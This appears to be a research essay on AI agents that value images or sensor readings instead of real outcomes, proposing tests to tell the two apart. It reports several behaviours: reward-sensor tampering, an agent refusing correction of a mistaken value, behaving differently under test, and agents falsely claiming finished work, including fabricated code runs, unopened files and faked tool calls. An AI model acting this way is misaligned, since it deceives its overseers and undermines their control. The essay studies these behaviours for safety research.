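Valuing the state of the world doesn't exclude valuing images, because images and cameras are in the world too. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make this point with a utility function that looks like a solution but isn't one. They split the state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, such as the water in the streets, and a function $d_s$ that describes what the agent's reward sensor does to the signal passing through it. If $u'(s)$ is the signal that goes in, the agent's utility could be

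$$u(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

This utility depends only on the state of the world, yet it is highest when the agent has jammed the sensor at its maximum. The utility must depend on $\check s$ alone so that tampering with the sensor doesn't change it. For the gate agent, "the camera shows a dry street" is as much a fact about the world as "the street is dry", so the designers still have to pick the right fact.

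Everitt and Hutter also propose a safeguard for an agent that learns its values from reward. The agent forecasts an action's reward twice, once from its knowledge of how the world and the sensor work, and once from its beliefs about what the operators value. It may take the action only if the forecasts agree. Suppose it believes the operators are equally likely to want the reservoir full or half empty. Both forecasts then give filling the reservoir a 50% chance of full reward. The first forecast gives jamming the sensor a 100% chance, but the second still gives it 50%, so the agent is not allowed to jam the sensor.

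They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that the fridge has milk, but seeing some should. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you already know what you will see, so you learn nothing about what is in the fridge.

Their proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and they leave open how to make the two forecasts agree reliably in honest situations. The safeguard can also fail if the values the agent considers possible include "whatever the sensor shows", because that hypothesis fits honest and faked rewards equally well, so no reward could count against it. The hypothesis may do no harm if the agent starts out thinking it very unlikely.

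### Finding a concept with labelled videos

Designers who can't define a concept may try to teach it by example. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam. The teacher means the label "strawberry" to apply to the object causing the pixels, but the AI might apply it to the pixels themselves, and then meet its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. The article *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger* adds that each label comes at the end of a long causal chain, running from a strawberry farm through the person who puts the fruit on a pedestal. The AI could learn another link in that chain instead of the strawberry.

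Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, proposes using a concept the agent already has to aim its values, where the agent is a future AI that learns in a way resembling the brain. In his account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a positive or negative value, which drives what the person does. If somebody you idolise tells you the moon is wonderful, your value for the concept "the moon" goes up. You then gaze at it more, perhaps apply to go there, and would be horrified by a plan to blow it up.

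The proposal is to do this deliberately with human flourishing:

1. The agent learns about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. It watches videos with labels that mark where people are flourishing, or where somebody says the words "human flourishing".
3. The designers find the activations that go with those labels.
4. They edit the agent so that any thought involving those activations has a high value.

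Byrnes himself points out that the activations might represent a person saying the words in a YouTube video rather than in real life. He considers this a fair objection and a possible failure. The designers would have to study when the activations occur and what they connect to before editing anything. He thinks it especially important that the agent treats the real world as real and YouTube videos as not real, and suggests that this might require training it in a robot body. Infants similarly seem to learn the difference between pictures and real things partly by handling them. However, training in a robot body would make the agent slower and more expensive to build.

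Even an agent that values the right concept would place some value on images of it. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If "the moon" is worth 10 and "a poster" is worth 0, the thought of a moon poster is worth 5 when both parts have equal weight. He says a moon-lover might well collect moon-themed trading cards. That is harmless in a person with limited time and space, but an agent that can produce billions of posters needs a value that doesn't add up over copies.

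### Can anyone value what they can't tell apart?

In the same post, Byrnes considers whether the agent would alter itself to believe falsely that people were flourishing, and he thinks it wouldn't. If he loved the moon, he wouldn't make himself believe that a paper circle taped to his ceiling was the moon, because he would judge that plan by his present values, under which the paper isn't the moon.

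A commenter objected that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil into their arms to imitate muscle, and some people who value harmony in a group merely avoid arguments. The commenter wrote, "You can't value what you can't perceive." Byrnes answered that he can care about the actual moon when it is out of sight, and even about creatures too far away to ever affect him.

The commenter then narrowed the objection to cases where a person has no way to represent how a thing differs from its imitation, rather than cases where the thing is merely out of sight. Someone who can't distinguish a happy smile from a pained one can only care about smiles. This narrower objection is right, because a value can't favour one of two things that the world model represents identically. But people and agents can represent distant things, so the objection doesn't show that they can't value them.

 

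The commenter's other, more troubling point is that judging plans by present values protects whichever values the agent has. An agent that thinks the paper is the moon will judge an offer of correction by that mistaken concept and will probably refuse it. Hibbard proved a similar result for his framework, showing that under some common assumptions an agent that can rewrite its own utility function will choose not to. This is reassuring only if the designers found the right concept, because the agent would keep a wrong one too.

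Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, says plans of this type have "severe issues", which may or may not be solvable. He worries most about what happens to the chosen concept as the agent keeps learning and meets situations unlike those in its training. For example, an agent that values human flourishing might try to stop people from changing themselves into something only slightly different from today's humans.

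### A thousand film clips and twenty more

Suppose an agent has watched a thousand labelled clips, and two concepts in its world model fit the labels: "people doing well" and "people shown doing well". In every clip, the people who look happy are happy and the people who look miserable are miserable. An ideal learner would update its odds like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{doing well}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{shown}\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{P(\text{doing well})}{P(\text{shown})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{doing well})}{P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{shown})}$$

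Both concepts predict every label equally well, so each of the thousand factors is 1 and the odds don't change. A million more clips of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

The designers now add twenty contrast clips, for which the concepts "doing well" and "shown doing well" give different labels. In one, actors laugh around a table in an advertisement, although they are cold and unpaid. In another, a blurred camera shows a bleak street whose residents are all indoors, warm and well. The labellers know what really happened, but get 5% of the labels wrong. A correct label is 95% likely if the concept is "doing well" and 5% likely if it is "shown doing well", a factor of 19 in favour of "doing well". Twenty correct labels give a factor of $19^{20}$, or about $4\times10^{25}$. With one wrong label, the average at this error rate, the factor is still $19^{18}$, or about $10^{23}$.

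The numbers are this large only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. If they know only what is in the clips, the actors will fool them every time, and all twenty labels will support the wrong concept. The labels help only if somebody checks what happened off camera.

The agent then has to choose between helping 100 people without filming them and making 10,000 clips that each show one actor doing well.

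| Plan | Value under "people doing well" | Value under "people shown doing well" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help 100 people | 100 | 0 |
| Make 10,000 clips | 0 | 10,000 |

An agent that is unsure which concept the designers meant might weight each one by its probability. It would then make the clips if the wrong concept had a probability above 1 in 101. Starting from even odds, one correct contrast label lowers that probability to 5%, so the agent still makes the clips. A second label lowers it to about 0.3%, and the agent helps the people. If the agent could make a million clips, it would need four labels before it chose to help the people.

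A trained network may not behave like this ideal learner. Its values might end up as a fixed blend, with 98% of the weight on the right concept and 2% on the wrong one. Helping people would then score 98 and making clips 200. More evidence about what the designers meant wouldn't help, because this agent isn't uncertain about what to value. Its designers would have to find the blend and change it.

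A concept such as "clips that the labellers mark" is even harder to exclude. It fits all 1,020 labels by definition, including the mistaken ones, just as "whatever the sensor shows" fits every reward. Contrast clips can't rule it out, so the designers would have to look for it inside the network, as Byrnes suggests.

### Values that depend on things nobody sees

Labelling the contrast clips required knowing what happened off camera, and for most of what people care about, nobody can know enough to label reliably. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world about as high as the others. When a picture does show mass graves, it probably shows them in a news broadcast, and the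 person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer a genocide that isn't reported in the news to one that is.

Most things people value are latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly. People see light and infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. If $Z$ stands for all these variables and $u(Z)$ for how good things are, a person cares about $u(Z)$ itself but can act only on an estimate of it, $\mathbb E[u(Z)\mid h]$, based on their experience $h$. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, even if they never find out. An AI that raised their estimate by deceiving them wouldn't give them what they want.

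But $Z$ belongs to the person's own world model, which may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, though ghosts may not exist. If an AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the mistakes. If it uses its own, more accurate model, the things the person values may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the variables in the person's model, if any do. Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures, but they would then have to predict the actions' consequences.

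The clip example assumed that the agent's model already contained the right concept, so the designers only had to select it. The pointers problem can arise before that step, if no single part of the model matches what people mean. Flourishing may well lack such a match, since Byrnes calls the concept a "not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations".

The difference between an event and its image may be easier to locate. Wentworth points out that even an alien would find the concept of a tree useful, because examining one tree helps it predict others. An agent that acts in the world has a similar reason to distinguish a flood from a film of one, because only the flood can spread to the next town. *The Pointers Problem* doesn't explain how to identify such shared concepts in general. Wentworth has since worked on a mathematical account of them, but in June 2026 a newcomer to that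 work reported in *A Test Suite for Concepts* that the work had big gaps and too few precise examples.

### Weeping for Anna Karenina

People already have values that respond to images without being satisfied by them. In 1975 the philosopher Colin Radford asked how anyone can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. Three claims seem true, but they can't all be:

- People feel pity for characters they know to be fictional.
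- To pity somebody, you have to believe that they exist and are suffering.
- People don't believe that fictional characters exist.

This is the paradox of fiction. Radford accepted all three claims as descriptions of how people normally feel and concluded that pity for Anna is incoherent. Kendall Walton, who treats fiction as a game of make-believe, denied the first claim. In his example, Charles watches a film in which a green slime comes towards the camera. His heart pounds, he grips his chair, and afterwards he says he was terrified. But he doesn't run out or warn anybody, so Walton concludes that he was afraid only within the game. Other philosophers reject the second claim and hold that vividly imagining somebody's suffering is enough for real pity.

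All of them have to explain why Charles stays in his seat. His body responds to the slime much as it would to a real danger, but he decides what to do knowing that the slime isn't there. Feeling and action can therefore be controlled separately, and whether something is real matters much more for action. Hibbard similarly reports that when he watches a film, he updates his models of make-believe worlds, which play a very different part in his motivation from his model of the real one. His introspection is weak evidence about how the brain does this, but anyone can observe that cinema audiences rarely call the police about crimes they see on screen.

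The separation suggests that a designer should put the check on reality at the point where the agent judges whether an action would change the real town or only a picture of it. The agent's values still have to respond to floods that haven't happened. To plan, the agent has to imagine the flood that would follow if it left a gate open, and count that flood against leaving it open. In Byrnes's account, too, the agent chooses a plan by valuing the thought of it.

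Such a gate still depends on correct information. Mythos 5 had something like this gate, since it changed its plan when the researchers told it plainly that its target was real, but it had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. People's gates also let some fiction through, since readers pick up false facts from novels and Charles gripped his chair.

### What a better world model would change

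Greater capability alone doesn't solve the problem. A sufficiently capable agent would understand that its designers wanted a dry town and not a picture of one, but understanding the difference doesn't make the agent care about it. Let $D$ be 1 if the town is dry and $C$ be 1 if the camera shows it as dry. An excellent model might correctly assign $P(D=1\mid h)=0.01$ and $P(C=1\mid h)=1$. If the agent's utility is $C$, its expected utility is already at the maximum. Improving the model might lower the first probability to 0.001, but the agent would still have no reason to act.

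Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent also understands its box. It uses the box only after becoming fairly sure that the box exists and can change its reward, so a better world model leads it to cheat sooner. Everitt and Hutter make the same point about chess. A moderately intelligent agent rewarded for winning will try to win, while a more intelligent one will realise that it can alter its reward sensor. The robot in the flooded school failed for a different reason. Its model was wrong about a wall, so the robot learned a false value.

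Capability helps in other ways. An agent's values can't depend on a distinction that its world model lacks, and an agent that knows how films are made needs fewer contrast clips to guess what the labellers meant. But the guess is only a belief, and the agent won't act on it unless its design makes it do so. An agent that learns its values from people, as Everitt and Hutter propose, has such a design if it treats people's labels and rewards as evidence of what they want, rather than as the thing to maximise.

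The designers in Byrnes's proposal also have to select the concept of flourishing at the right time, after the agent has learned it but before the agent is able and willing to stop them. Byrnes hopes the agent will learn the concept long before it gains that ability, and suggests at first keeping the agent isolated or letting it learn only by watching. But an agent that only watches may have the most trouble learning that videos aren't real.

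Yudkowsky describes a modest version of success that would still be hard to achieve. An agent with concepts for both its sense data and their causes would learn a goal from examples. It would pursue the real thing even though it could fool its own senses or make fake objects.

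## How confusion about reality could be measured

An agent that cares about the river and one that cares about a picture of it can behave alike for a long time, so designers need tests that tell them apart. The word-pair task from the hallucination research already tests a simpler ability, distinguishing what you produced from what somebody gave you. Language models can do a nearly identical task.

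### Words the model read and words it wrote

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families on the task. In half the trials, a model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and supplied the second itself. In both cases, it then answered whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

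When asked about a word's source within the same trial, all six models correctly identified every word they had generated themselves, but a model that always answered "mine" would do the same. Their accuracy varied on the words they had to copy. The smaller Gemma model got only 48% of these right when the steps arrived as separate messages, while Llama 3.3 got all of them right. Models sometimes wrote down a different word from the one they were given to copy, and these copying errors were the best predictor of a wrong answer when they were later asked about the source.

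In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. This time they identified the source of given words more often than that of their own words, with 66% correct compared with 48%. Without feedback the gap was wider, at 76% and 38%. Ranjan and colleagues connect this to Johnson's theory, in which perceived items leave richer traces than imagined ones. But most of the models may just have tended to answer "given". One of the larger Gemma models gave that answer for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

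The failures are surprising because the model can normally read the whole conversation, including markers that show who wrote what. The researchers left the limit on how much text each model could read at the software's default, so some conversations may have lost their early pairs. But Llama 3.3 did well, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Feedback after each answer removed the average gap, leaving both kinds of word at about 57%, but the models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 improved with the shorter list, while the smaller Gemma began consistently giving the wrong answer, which requires some information about the right one. Copying errors also became much more common with feedback.

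The models' confidence no longer tracked their accuracy after the delay. On the six-point scale, they were on average only 0.001 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For Llama 3.3 with the shorter list and feedback, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. All six models are more than a year old and much weaker than current agents, so these percentages may not apply to newer systems.

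### Reports of actions that never happened

An agent that loses track of sources could also mistake an action it planned for one it took, much as Goff and Roediger's volunteers did with the toothpicks. Agents do report actions they never took. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, and defended such false claims at length when challenged. OpenAI attributed the false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

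The problem has persisted since that remedy. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 newer models review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's security. They checked the record of each agent's actions and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Agents claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 28%, and admitted it in the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which came after the remedy, claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

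Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But these rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers made the collections large and awkward after simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that invented actions are only a small share of the false claims agents make about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, and only 4% misstated what the agent had done or when. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), misreported actions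 make up 10.3% of the agent failures that users described, but this figure doesn't measure how often they occur across tasks.

These false reports may not come from confusion. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, or that models learned to claim completion on tasks so easy that the claim was always true. Either could happen in an agent with an accurate record of its own actions. To test whether an agent is confused, researchers could interrupt it before its final report and ask it to list the files it had opened and those it only planned to open. An agent that gives the right lists and then claims a complete review isn't confused about what it did. An agent that lists planned files as opened has made something like the toothpick mistake.

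### Sensitivity and the readiness to say "real"

Two models can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be unable to distinguish real items from fictional ones, while the other can distinguish them but labels too many as real. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse this kind of judgement, measures the two problems separately.

The theory assumes that every item provides some amount of evidence that it is real. Real items provide more on average, but the amounts vary, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The model says "real" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Let $H$ be the share of real items it calls real and $F$ the share of fictional items it calls real. Then

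$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance along a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.96)=1.75$ and $z(0.02)=-2.05$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. When $d'$ is 0, the model can't distinguish the groups. The criterion, $c$, is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means the model labels something "real" only when the evidence is stronger than at the midpoint, and a negative value means weaker evidence is enough.

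Suppose a model classifies 96% of real items and 2% of fictional items as real. Its sensitivity is $1.75-(-2.05)=3.80$ and its criterion is 0.15, so it distinguishes the groups very well and is slightly biased toward classifying items as fictional. After further training, it classifies 95% of real items and 55% of fictional items as real. The first and last rows of the table show these results, and the middle rows show the results if only one of the two numbers had changed.

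| | Real items called real | Fictional items called real | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 96% | 2% | 3.80 | 0.15 |
| If only the criterion had moved | 99.7% | 15% | 3.80 | −0.89 |
| If only sensitivity had fallen | 73% | 18% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| After training | 95% | 55% | 1.52 | −0.89 |

The model has therefore become both worse at telling the groups apart and much more biased toward answering "real". Instructions or a different weighting of errors might move the criterion back, but changing the cutoff can't restore lost sensitivity. A negative criterion isn't always a fault, as the flood call-out showed.

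Nutter and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for the training on invented documents. When answering freely before training, Qwen3-14B called 99.7% of real entities and 1.4% of made-up ones real. After training, it called 98.5% of real entities and 58.2% of made-up ones real. Its sensitivity fell from about 4.9 to 2.0 and its criterion moved from about −0.3 to −1.2, so reality drift seems to involve both changes.

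The estimate of lost sensitivity is fragile, however, because it depends on the 1.5% of answers in which the trained model denied that something real existed. If only the criterion had moved, the model should have made almost no such mistakes, but a few stray errors would produce the same figures without any loss of sensitivity. Ranjan and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem in their first experiment, where every model identified all of its own words and $d'$ could no longer separate sensitivity from bias. The measure was more informative after the delay. Without feedback, most models had a $d'$ near 0, while Llama 3.3 reached 2.0 with the shorter list. With feedback, the smaller Gemma had a $d'$ of about −0.95 on that list because its answers were reversed.

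### Remembering an item without its source

A two-way choice can't show whether a model has forgotten a word or only where it came from. In 1990 the psychologists William Batchelder and David Riefer published a statistical model that separates these failures from guessing. The test must include some new words, so that a person can answer "given", "mine" or "new".

In a simplified version, the person recognizes an old item with probability $D$, and then remembers its source with probability $d$. If the source is missing, the person guesses "given" with probability $a$. If the person doesn't recognize the item at all, they still guess that it is old with probability $b$, and then guess "given" with probability $g$. The chance of correctly answering "given" is the sum of three routes:

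$$P(\text{“given”}\mid\text{given})=D\,d+D(1-d)\,a+(1-D)\,b\,g$$

The first route is remembering both the item and its source, the second is remembering the item and guessing the source correctly, and the third is guessing both. Researchers can estimate $b$ and $g$ from answers to the new items, because there is nothing to remember about those items. The full model lets $D$ and $d$ differ between the two sources, which gives it seven unknowns but only six independent results to fit. Researchers therefore have to assume that some of the unknowns are equal.

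Ranjan and colleagues didn't include new words, but the model still gives another way to read their results. Suppose the language models recognized every word ($D=1$) and remembered the source equally well for both kinds of word. They would score 76% and 38% if they remembered the source 15% of the time and otherwise guessed "given" 72% of the time. The apparent advantage for given words could therefore come entirely from guessing. The scores are averages over six quite different models, so the calculation shows only that the reversal isn't good evidence of better memory for what a model read.

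Papers written by AI agents contain a similar mistake. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, agents work on open research problems by running experiments and writing papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims in 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

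In Batchelder and Riefer's terms, the item is retained but its source is lost. A checker that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But they could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify, so failing to find a number's source is poor evidence that the number is false.

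### A proposed test set

The tests so far cover words, entities, files and numbers, but none of them checks both what a model says about an event and what it does about it. The test set proposed here would start with perhaps 200 events, such as a gate failing and water entering a school, and present each one in matched versions.

| Unreal version | Real counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| A chapter of a novel | A news report |
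| A staged film | Unedited footage |
| A generated image | A photograph |
| A plan the agent has only imagined | A log of actions it took |
| A simulation of a gate and its controls | A small working gate on a laboratory tank |

The versions should match in length, vividness and plausibility. Some of the news should be dramatic and some of the fiction dull, so that a model can't succeed by treating vivid writing as false. Each copy of the model would see only one version of an event, because seeing several would reveal the purpose of the test. With 200 events per version, an error rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

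Researchers would score each version in four ways:

- **Stated status:** Did this event happen, did it not, or is there no way to tell?
- **Internal reading:** Does a probe trained on other events classify this one as real?
- **Inference:** Does the model use the event to answer a question about the actual world, such as whether the next town is in danger?
- **Action:** With working tools and no mention of the question, does the model warn somebody or shut a gate?

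The scores are most useful when they disagree, because a correct statement doesn't guarantee correct behavior, as Mythos 5 showed. A model that calls the novel fictional but then predicts a flood in the next town isn't using what it knows about the novel to make its prediction, like Marsh's readers. If its statement and inference are both right but it still sends a warning, the problem is in how it chooses actions.

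None of these scores would measure what the agent values. A test of its values would have to make the agent choose between a plan that changes an event and a plan that changes a depiction of it.

| Plan | Houses kept dry | What the camera shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | A flooded street |
| B | 7 | A dry street |

The researchers truthfully tell the agent what each plan does and that the system will delete the camera's output before anyone sees it. They then ask the agent how many houses each plan keeps dry. If it answers correctly and still reliably chooses plan B, it is giving up three dry houses for a better picture, which would show that it values depictions. By varying the number of houses, researchers could find out how many the agent would give up for the better picture.

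Other results would point to other faults. An agent that chooses plan B because it thinks the street is dry is confused about reality. One that chooses it only when the operators are watching may value their approval. An agent might also have good reason to protect the picture if engineers rely on the camera, so nobody should be using the camera during the test. Researchers would need to repeat the test with written reports and simulations before concluding that the agent values depictions in general.

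### How such tests could mislead

A forced choice between two words can produce a score even when the model wouldn't naturally use either. Nutter and colleagues compared the probabilities of words such as "real" and "fictional", but with most of their wordings, these words together typically had less than 5% of the total probability. When they let the trained Qwen model write freely, its score for famous fiction was 30% instead of 53%, though its score for made-up entities hardly changed. The two methods agreed closely on which models had drifted most.

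Free answers are also hard to score, because a model can reply that it has never heard of something. Only about a third of the directly trained Llama model's answers about made-up entities were clear about whether the entity existed. Its score was 60 points higher than the grafted model's if the researchers discarded the unclear answers, and 25 points higher if they counted each one as half real. The proposed test should therefore offer "no way to tell" as an answer and report how often models choose it.

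Wording also affects the score. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept the seven that, before training, best separated real entities from unreal ones. Because those wordings were selected for high scores, their scores would probably fall somewhat later through regression to the mean, but a 56-point loss from this alone is unlikely. Whenever one of the seven questions names both options, "real" comes first, so a model that had started choosing the first option would look credulous. Ranjan and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the order in half of their trials.

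All 50 real entities in Nutter's test are well known, such as Mount Everest and penicillin, so a model could reject made-up names just because they are unfamiliar. The famous fictional names show whether a model calls everything familiar real. Adding obscure real things, such as a small village or a little-used drug, would show whether it rejects everything unfamiliar, and would also lower the near-perfect scores that make sensitivity hard to estimate.

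A model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of what it believes, especially after training on that reasoning, so developers should keep the proposed scores out of training. Behaviour isn't conclusive either. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have measured belief in statements about a model's own situation, because a model that merely goes along with such a statement may behave like one that believes it.

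Internal readings offer a separate check, but they have their own errors. When Nutter's group tested their truth probes on a kind of statement left out of the probes' training, the average score for Qwen was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the worst combination of layer and statement type, the score was 0.62. A probe for the proposed test would also have to distinguish "this happened" from "this is true in the story", which ordinary truth probes tend not to do.

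The results can also depend on the choice of judge and how it is used. In Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the unfaithful claims when researchers simply asked it to look for them, and 87% when they used it in a detector built around known types of error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess the integrity of 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as the official judge.

The hardest problem is that a test of whether a model can recognize staged events is itself staged. If researchers invent both the fictional flood and the supposedly real one, a model that answers that no flood is happening is right, but the scoring would count its answer as an error. The model could also act differently if it suspects a test. Training it to believe that it isn't being tested is a poor solution, because implanting false beliefs can damage its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

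The word-pair and file-review experiments have the considerable advantage of measuring facts that are real even inside a test, such as whether an agent wrote a word or opened a file. The researchers still have to keep the agent from tampering with the record of what it did. In one 2026 incident that Smyth and colleagues describe, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

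Researchers could use the laboratory tank to measure confusion about events outside the agent. They could truthfully tell an agent that the water is real, ask it to prevent an overflow, and let it either close the gate or replace the camera image. They could then check whether the floor is wet. Good behaviour with the tank would be only limited evidence of what the agent would do in a flood, because the stakes would be small and the researchers would set the goal.
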